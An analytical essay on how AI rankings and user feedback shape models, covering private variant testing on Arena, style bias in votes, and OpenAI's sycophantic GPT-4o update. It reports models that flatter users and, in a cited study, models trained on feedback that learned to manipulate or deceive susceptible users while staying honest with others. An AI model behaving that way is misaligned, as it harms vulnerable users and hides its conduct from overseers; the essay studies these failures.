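Arena also discards some votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 it has capped the number of votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. It also drops conversations in which a visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4 percent. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This should catch people who click at random, but if Arena judged anomalies by disagreement with other voters, it would also remove the votes of some people with unusual tastes.

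In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted with a comparison. It found that these voters favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. To correct the models' scores, it added a term for each bias to the formula.

### Private tests before release

A lab can enter an unreleased model on Arena under a code name and learn its score in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how labs used this option by combining records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed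 a model to a company if it consistently named that company, but acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. Arena published scores only for models that labs released, so the public could not see how the other variants had done.

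In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company, then called LMArena, denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and that large labs tested more because they built more. It also said that since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company where most of the paper's authors worked, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four Cohere variants on the main site. They said they had submitted these as experiments for the study and that Cohere had never tested privately before.

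LMArena also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, saying it had published the policy on 1 March 2024. A post from that date by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, mentioned working with developers on "preview testing". But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly say that every developer could test several variants. Even a policy open to everyone favours the labs that know about it, and Cohere's researchers say they did not learn that some labs were testing several variants until they contacted Arena in November 2024 about how rarely their own model appeared.

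### The best of 27

Testing many variants of a model raises a lab's published score even if the variants are all equally good. A variant's measured score is its true score plus an error, which depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. A lab that releases the variant with the highest measured score will usually pick one whose error raised its score.

One variant has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring at least 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that none of 27 variants does so is 0.975²⁷, or about 50 percent, so the luckiest of 27 typically scores about two standard errors too high. To find the exact average, let Φ(x) be the chance that one normally distributed error falls below x. The chance that all N errors fall below x is then Φ(x)^N, and averaging over that distribution gives the expected largest error, m_N. If σ is the standard error of one variant's score,

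expected score of the chosen variant = true score + m_N × σ

For N = 27, m_N is 2.0. If a variant meets equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, and there are no ties, n votes give its score a standard error of about 347/√n points.

| Variants tested | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Points gained with 1,000 votes each | Points gained with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
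| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not indicate different performance. That is correct. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But a lab that could publish only the higher score would still have gained several places by luck.

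The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objected to a claimed boost of more than 100 points because it came from simulated scores whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, which used real Arena data, found a boost of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points, so LMArena's estimate is plausible for equally good variants.

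Most of the remaining gap arises because the two sides count different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points at 3,000 votes, or 11 at 1,000, so the variants must also differ in how much voters like them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, argues that these differences are not a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

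Votes cast after release reduce the advantage from luck, because the lab has already chosen its variant. If Arena pools the test votes with fresh ones, the advantage shrinks in proportion to the test votes' share of the total. A 22-point advantage from 1,000 test votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 2 points after 9,000. If Arena discarded the test votes at release, the expected advantage would disappear immediately. But a new ranking attracts the most attention at launch, when Arena has the fewest fresh votes.

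Score differences that reflect real voter preferences persist when models are retested. Singh and colleagues also tested two release candidates for a larger Aya model. At the extremes, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, a gap that is probably too large to be due to luck alone. A lab that tests both versions can release the one voters prefer and keep its advantage indefinitely. Whether users benefit depends on why voters preferred that version.

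### The Llama 4 that voters saw

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the study, Meta may have used a version on Arena that was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one available to users.

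In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena confirmed that the version on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected of developers. Arena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site, and promised to tighten its policy.

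Surge AI, one of the large vendors, published an example of the special version's style. When asked what time it was, the model produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer. One example can't show how the model usually behaved, but the other evidence also suggests that presentation helped it. In a later analysis that corrected scores for formatting, emojis and emotional tone, Arena reported that the special Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

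This problem is harder to fix than the luck in choosing the best of 27. The voters presumably preferred the special version's answers, so more votes would only have confirmed its score. Some voters might have changed their minds after checking the facts, but an unpaid visitor has little reason to spend ten minutes doing that.

### Correcting for style

The site's organisers already knew that presentation affected votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extended the Bradley-Terry formula to separate a model's style from the rest of its appeal:

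log-odds that A wins = strength_A − strength_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then rescaled so that the four are comparable. A 20-word gap therefore counts as a much larger difference between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the formula to the votes gives estimates of both the γ values and the models' strengths.

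Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each coefficient measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference, an answer that is longer by that much wins 56 percent of the time against an otherwise equal one. That win rate corresponds to about 43 points on Arena's scale, roughly twice what a lab could expect to gain by choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants.

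The correction changed the ranking considerably. xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first. The later analysis of tone found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and that neutral answers lost on average to every other tone except mildly negative ones.

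LMSYS warned that these figures come from observing votes, not from an experiment. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length may also remove credit for the explanation. Correcting for length bias in reward models raises the same difficulty. The formula corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a lab could still gain by making a model funnier or more flattering.

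In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena reported checking more than 2 million claims from real conversations. By default, accuracy made up 25 percent of the score and voters' preferences the rest. Arena says a model that is not factual essentially cannot reach the top of this ranking. But visitors had to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, so at launch it did not affect the ranking most people saw.

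That month Arena also began using reward models trained on its voters' choices to rank new models on release. It trained its image reward model on more than 3 million comparisons. Users get a ranking sooner, but it is based on the tastes of past voters and, unlike a private test, includes no new human votes that could correct it.

### Who gets the questions

A lab also learns what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. By their estimate, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models had received another 8.9 percent.

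The differences arose partly because Arena showed some models much more often. At their peaks, Google and OpenAI each had a single model in 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while Reka, a small developer, peaked at 3.3 percent. A lab that runs its own model for Arena also sees every prompt sent to it, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20 percent of the data involving its model. Testing more variants brings in more prompts too. In the researchers' own experiment, Cohere's share rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three.

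LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9 percent of the total. It said the 8.8 percent implied by the study left out open-weight models such as Llama. The figures are compatible, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6 percent. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. A site that depends on volunteers has good reason to do this, but the policy also gives the leading labs more data to help them stay ahead.

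To test how useful such data is, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o choosing the winner.

| Share of training material from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
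|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112 percent is a relative increase, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent of comparisons won on ArenaHard. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result does not establish a gain of that size among human voters on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had correlated very closely with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

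The researchers regard the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. That goes further than the evidence, because MMLU tests knowledge in exam form, and a model could become more helpful in conversation without doing better on it. But Arena's questions are not typical of all uses either. Its visitors are disproportionately software developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 also appeared again word for word in January, so a lab that has one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's.

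### Models that stop appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had removed 80 percent of proprietary models, 88 percent of open-weight models and 89 percent of fully open-source ones, so a proprietary model was 1.5 to 2 times as likely as an open one to remain in use.

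Removing a model can distort the ranking because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts grew from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was removed early would keep a score based mostly on English. In a simulation, the researchers invented four models that were good at different tasks and gradually shifted the questions from one task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the others, because their scores still depended on its old results. The researchers made up the win rates, so the simulation shows that removal can distort a ranking but does not measure how much it distorts Arena's.

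LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. In July 2025 it also began giving less weight to comparisons that occur often. This reduces the influence of frequently shown models on the scores, but it can't replace the missing comparisons on newer questions or change who receives the data.

### What changed and what did not

Arena has since adopted several of the changes it promised. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until they received enough fresh votes after release. Its earlier proposal had set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes and applied only to developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. By April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required any lab that wanted a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that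 the public would get the same model. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows labs to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Labs cannot withdraw a publicly available model once testing has begun, and Arena publishes its score whatever the result.

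Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants a developer could test at once, for example at three. They also wanted it to choose pairings according to how uncertain the scores were, a method that Arena's own researchers had proposed, and to retire equal shares of proprietary and open models. TechCrunch reported that LMArena rejected the proposal on private scores, saying it "makes no sense" to show scores for unreleased models. This objection has some merit, since visitors cannot use a variant that Meta abandoned.

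A compromise would be to publish how many variants a lab tested. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote with that number and the scores of the unreleased variants. A reader would need only the number of variants and the number of votes to estimate, using the formula above, how much of a new model's lead might be luck. The unreleased variants' scores would also show whether the lab had produced a generally strong family of models or one variant that happened to suit Arena's voters.

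### Payment by the companies it ranks

Arena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, giving labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing, so Arena can't count on this revenue continuing. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

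Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies whose products it ranks, as credit rating agencies do from the issuers of the bonds they rate. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investment research profile, labs pay based on how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use, while voters are unpaid. Arena therefore has a financial reason to let labs run many tests. If labs pay for their private tests this way, a cap of three variants would probably reduce its sales.

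Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues, on the other hand, that labs want the ranking only because people believe it is hard to buy, so any sign that Arena favours its customers would make the ranking less valuable to everyone, including those customers. When Arena announced its October funding, it described itself as the neutral third party that the world needs. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which makes it harder to alter a customer's score without anyone noticing.

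This argument applies best to secretly raising one customer's score, because the customer's rivals would object and might leave. It applies less well to rules that help all the large labs, since none of them would have a reason to complain. Most of the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised were of this kind, and outsiders could not find the private tests in Arena's published data. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* adds that labs have a growing incentive to tune models for Arena's voters before release. That could make the ranking a poorer guide to everyday use even if Arena treats every lab fairly.

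Arena introduced AI Evaluations months after the study came out, so payments for the product can't have caused the practices that the study documented. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems may have developed gradually, as a small group of organisers made concessions to large developers. Nothing in the evidence shows Arena raising a score in return for money, but the product gives it a new reason to keep rules that began when it was an academic project.

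Arena's critics have interests too. Surge AI says it disagreed with 52 percent of the 500 Arena votes it examined, and accuses voters of rewarding answers that merely look competent. Surge competes with Arena, so it benefits if labs come to distrust volunteer voters. Its figure also depends on which votes it examined and on its own judgment of which answer was better. Votes cast at random would have differed from Surge's judgment only about half the time.

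Cohere sells models that rank below those of the largest labs, and the researchers disclosed that they began the study out of frustration with how rarely Arena showed a Cohere model. One of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models also rarely appeared. People other than competitors doubted the ranking too. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, grew suspicious when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far above the rest, The Decoder reported. The study's central finding does not depend on the researchers' motives, because LMArena confirmed that labs could test several variants in private and publish a score only for the one they released. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

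## Thumbs, A/B tests and return visits in ChatGPT

Labs have to learn the tastes of Arena's voters from outside, but OpenAI collects ChatGPT's ratings itself, decides how much they count, and earns money when the raters keep coming back. It gathers three main kinds of user signals, or feedback from ordinary use of ChatGPT. People can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI sometimes shows them two answers and asks which is better. It also tracks how often they return.

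In April 2025 these signals helped make ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew an update within days. OpenAI has given its own account of the episode, and newspapers have interviewed employees, many of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI's account and the newspapers' mostly agree, but they differ on how clearly anyone had warned about flattery.

### The update according to OpenAI

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explained in its 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it trains models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The signals chosen and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

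OpenAI combined several changes in this update, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which compares the results of giving different versions to different groups of users. But some expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already said, in a passage Fortune quoted, that the assistant exists to help users and not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time".

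OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

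A few days before the post-mortem, OpenAI had given a shorter explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". There it described thumbs clicks as a normal part of how it teaches models, but in the post-mortem it called the thumbs signal an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, such as to select training examples, but neither statement explains the difference.

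### How a change of weights can reverse a model's behaviour

OpenAI did not give the weights in its post-mortem, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary reward has the rest, the combined scores are

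candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two answers score equally when w is one third, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is larger. Training then magnifies small differences in score, as it did in the earlier length example. The last column below uses the same formula and penalty weight (λ = 0.04) as that example, and assumes the model originally gave both answers equally often.

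| Weight of user feedback | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 38% |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 92% |

Two changes that are harmless alone can together make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose one change gives user feedback 20 percent of the weight and another adds 15 percent. If the lab tests each change separately, the candid answer scores higher both times. With both changes, user feedback has 35 percent of the weight, and the flattering answer scores 0.705 to the candid answer's 0.695. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but it had no test for sycophancy, so its results would not have revealed such a reversal.

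The threshold also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the candid answer leads by a on the primary reward and the flattering one leads by b with users, flattery wins once

w > a / (a + b)

Here a is 0.2 and b is 0.4. If the lab rescaled user feedback so that b became 0.8, without changing the weights, the threshold would fall from a third to a fifth.

### The version called HH

In November 2025 the New York Times published a longer account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The article reports that engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, a version that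 employees came to call HH stood out.

| | OpenAI's post-mortem | Employees' accounts in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| User tests | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| Testers' doubts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off (one member) and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (three employees) |

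The accounts differ most in the second row. OpenAI described the testers' concern as a vague one about tone and style. The employees said a team called Model Behavior had found that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody entered it in the formal test results, and OpenAI did say it had been discussing the risk for a while. But if the employees are right, the people who made the decision had a more specific warning available than the post-mortem suggests.

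The accounts give similar explanations of the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

The most important detail the Times added concerns daily return visits to ChatGPT. OpenAI had mentioned "usage patterns" only as one of the things it looks at in A/B tests. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was "controversial at the time" among researchers. By April 2025, how often people returned had become an important metric.

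User signals can therefore influence a model twice, first through the reward during training and again when they help OpenAI decide which finished version to release. Choosing the version with the highest return rate pushes successive models towards whatever brings people back, even if the reward doesn't include return visits. Suppose the true daily return rates of five candidates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of the five will on average be about 0.6 points above the mean. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If it had chosen each this way and the gains carried over, they would have added almost three points. Some of that increase might come from better answers and some from flattery, and the return rate alone could not show how much came from each.

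Going back to the previous version did not remove all of the flattery either. That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. In a post on X after HH's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses".

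### Local user preference optimization

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI began relying on user signals before the April update. They reported that a shift towards user feedback, and away from professionals' evaluations, had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Low (2025) reproduces the report at length in a blog post, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

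People involved in training the model told the Journal that OpenAI called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Arena, whose ranking the company followed closely, it did far better than expected.

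The method also increased use. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as "a 'wow' bump" rather than a small but statistically significant one. Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. Another person said the company was training a model to copy users' preferences, which it could then use to "max out the score".

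These recollections are anonymous, and former participants may exaggerate a decision that later went badly, but they fit OpenAI's own account. They also suggest that user preferences had already shaped the model for a year when the thumbs signal was added, which would help explain why GG was sycophantic too.

### What a click leaves out

A thumbs-up records how a person felt just after reading an answer. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure medicine usually can't judge whether the answer is right, only whether it is clear, quick or reassuring. A user who gets bad advice about a quarrel may click thumbs-up that night and discover the damage a week later, when they are unlikely to go back and change the rating.

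The people who click may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that, of a million users, 60 percent would on reflection prefer a candid answer and the rest enjoy flattery. If those who enjoy flattery click 2 percent of the time and the others 1 percent, OpenAI would receive 8,000 clicks for the flattering answer and 6,000 for the candid one. Collecting more clicks would not correct this. Side-by-side choices avoid one weakness of thumbs, since the person compares two answers to the same question, but the person still chooses before seeing the consequences.

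A return visit is even harder to interpret because the user hasn't judged anything. People come back because the last answer helped, because it didn't and they need another, or because they are lonely. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges part of this problem, saying that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) studied this ambiguity in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, a person has considered preferences but sometimes acts on impulses that conflict with them. The platform's designers want only to benefit users, but can observe only what users do. They can still fail to do so, because some people spend a long time on a platform and get very little from it. Engagement may rise steadily as the platform changes, until users suddenly decide it is not worth using and quit.

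Return visits can rise while the benefit to users falls. Suppose someone opens a chatbot three times a week for help that is worth 5 points to them each time. A chattier version gives the same help but also draws them into eleven more conversations a week, each of which sets them back a point in lost sleep or neglected work. Their weekly benefit falls from 15 points to 4, while their visits rise from 3 to 14. A company that tracked only visits would conclude that the new version was a great success.

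The best field evidence comes from social media. In an audit of Twitter first circulated in 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They also asked the users what they thought of both sets. The ranking amplified angry tweets and tweets hostile to political opponents. Users generally said they preferred the tweets it selected, but not the political ones. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted on most subjects, but a poor one on politics, which provokes strong reactions. Survey answers aren't fully considered judgments either, but they are at least responses to a question about what people value.

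The result does not transfer directly to ChatGPT, which doesn't rank other people's posts, but emotional conversations may be a similar exception. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Whether or not heavy use caused these outcomes, it was not a sign that people were doing well.

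### Rewards from a small group of users

An average can also hide severe effects on a few people. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. In an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group, about 70 people per group would show such signs. If a new version made all 70 start returning every day, the group's return rate would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points. If half the users return daily, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.2 points between groups this size. The test would not detect the change, and if it did, the increase would count in the new version's favour.

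*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could exploit such a group. The researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. One told a recovering drug user to take more of the drug. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

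Suppose susceptible users rate a manipulative answer 0.9 and an honest one 0.5, while everyone else rates the manipulative answer 0.1 and the honest one 0.7. Training for high ratings then favours a model that manipulates susceptible users and is honest with everyone else.

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.116 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.696 |
| Manipulate only the susceptible 2% | 0.704 |

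On average, the third strategy scores less than a hundredth of a point higher than the second. But reinforcement learning compares different answers to the same prompt, and in a susceptible user's conversation the manipulative answer scores 0.4 points higher. The model can therefore learn to manipulate these users without scoring lower elsewhere. Someone who inspected a random sample of conversations would find honest answers in 98 percent of them.

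Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers trained directly on the simulated feedback, whereas OpenAI mixes user feedback with other rewards. The study shows that the mechanism works, but not that ChatGPT learned to target anyone. It does make memory more important, because a model with access to a user's history has more information about which answers that person rewards. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

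The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Families have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much AI causes such crises and whether those affected would have become ill anyway. That question can't be settled from individual cases, and many of them involve months of conversation, while HH was available for four days.

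### The case for listening to users

Users have information that hired raters lack. The person who asked for an email to a landlord knows the landlord and can tell whether the tone is right and whether the draft saved time, while a contractor rating the same email can only guess. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored those clicks would miss many ordinary failures.

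Hired raters, the alternative to user feedback, have their own biases. They work under time limits and apply guidelines that express the lab's opinions, and laboratory studies found that they also favor answers that agree with the user. Replacing hundreds of millions of users with a few hundred professionals would give more influence to whoever selects and instructs them.

Users also helped expose the problem with the April update. The most vocal ones complained about the flattery immediately, and OpenAI was watching user feedback over the weekend when it decided to act. The A/B test had counted users' choices and visits, which gave a misleading signal, but users explained in their complaints what was wrong. People may also like flattery in a single answer but find it irritating after twenty.

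Some people also defended GPT-4o after thinking about it. When OpenAI replaced it with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. One user, quoted by Low, argued on Reddit that people's strong bonds with 4o should count "as a measure of success". Writing such an argument takes more thought than an impulsive click, so it is hard to say this person doesn't know what they want, although people who write in defence of a product are rarely typical of its users.

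OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also argued that its goals matched those of its users, because people will want to keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them.

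That argument is sound when users can tell whether the product is helping, since a subscriber whose code keeps crashing will leave. But someone who feels understood may stay subscribed for years whether or not the advice is good. Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show that a company's good intentions don't solve this problem if it sees only users' behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier statement, it said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

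OpenAI made a more concrete change in training GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a reward signal. In the weighting example, this would be like adding a third term that penalises the flattering answer. If the term lowered the flattering answer's score by 0.15 and didn't change the candid answer's score, user feedback would need more than 58 percent of the weight for the flattering answer to score higher.

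On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The A/B results are more informative because they come from real conversations, but both measures depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that method detects while keeping subtler forms.

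Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media told the Times that GPT-5 was better than 4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent.

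In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example of the goal, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". According to the Journal, Altman now thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could benefit from the rest. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* interpreted the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if it made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The quoted words don't establish this, since "better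 use" could include filtering out flattery. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

### User signals in 2026

OpenAI has continued to use signals from its users. One well-documented example is the router that launched with GPT-5, which decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI trains it continuously on which responses people prefer, when they switch models, and how often answers are correct. The correctness data provide a check on users' preferences, but only where OpenAI can measure correctness, which it can't do for advice about a friendship, for example.

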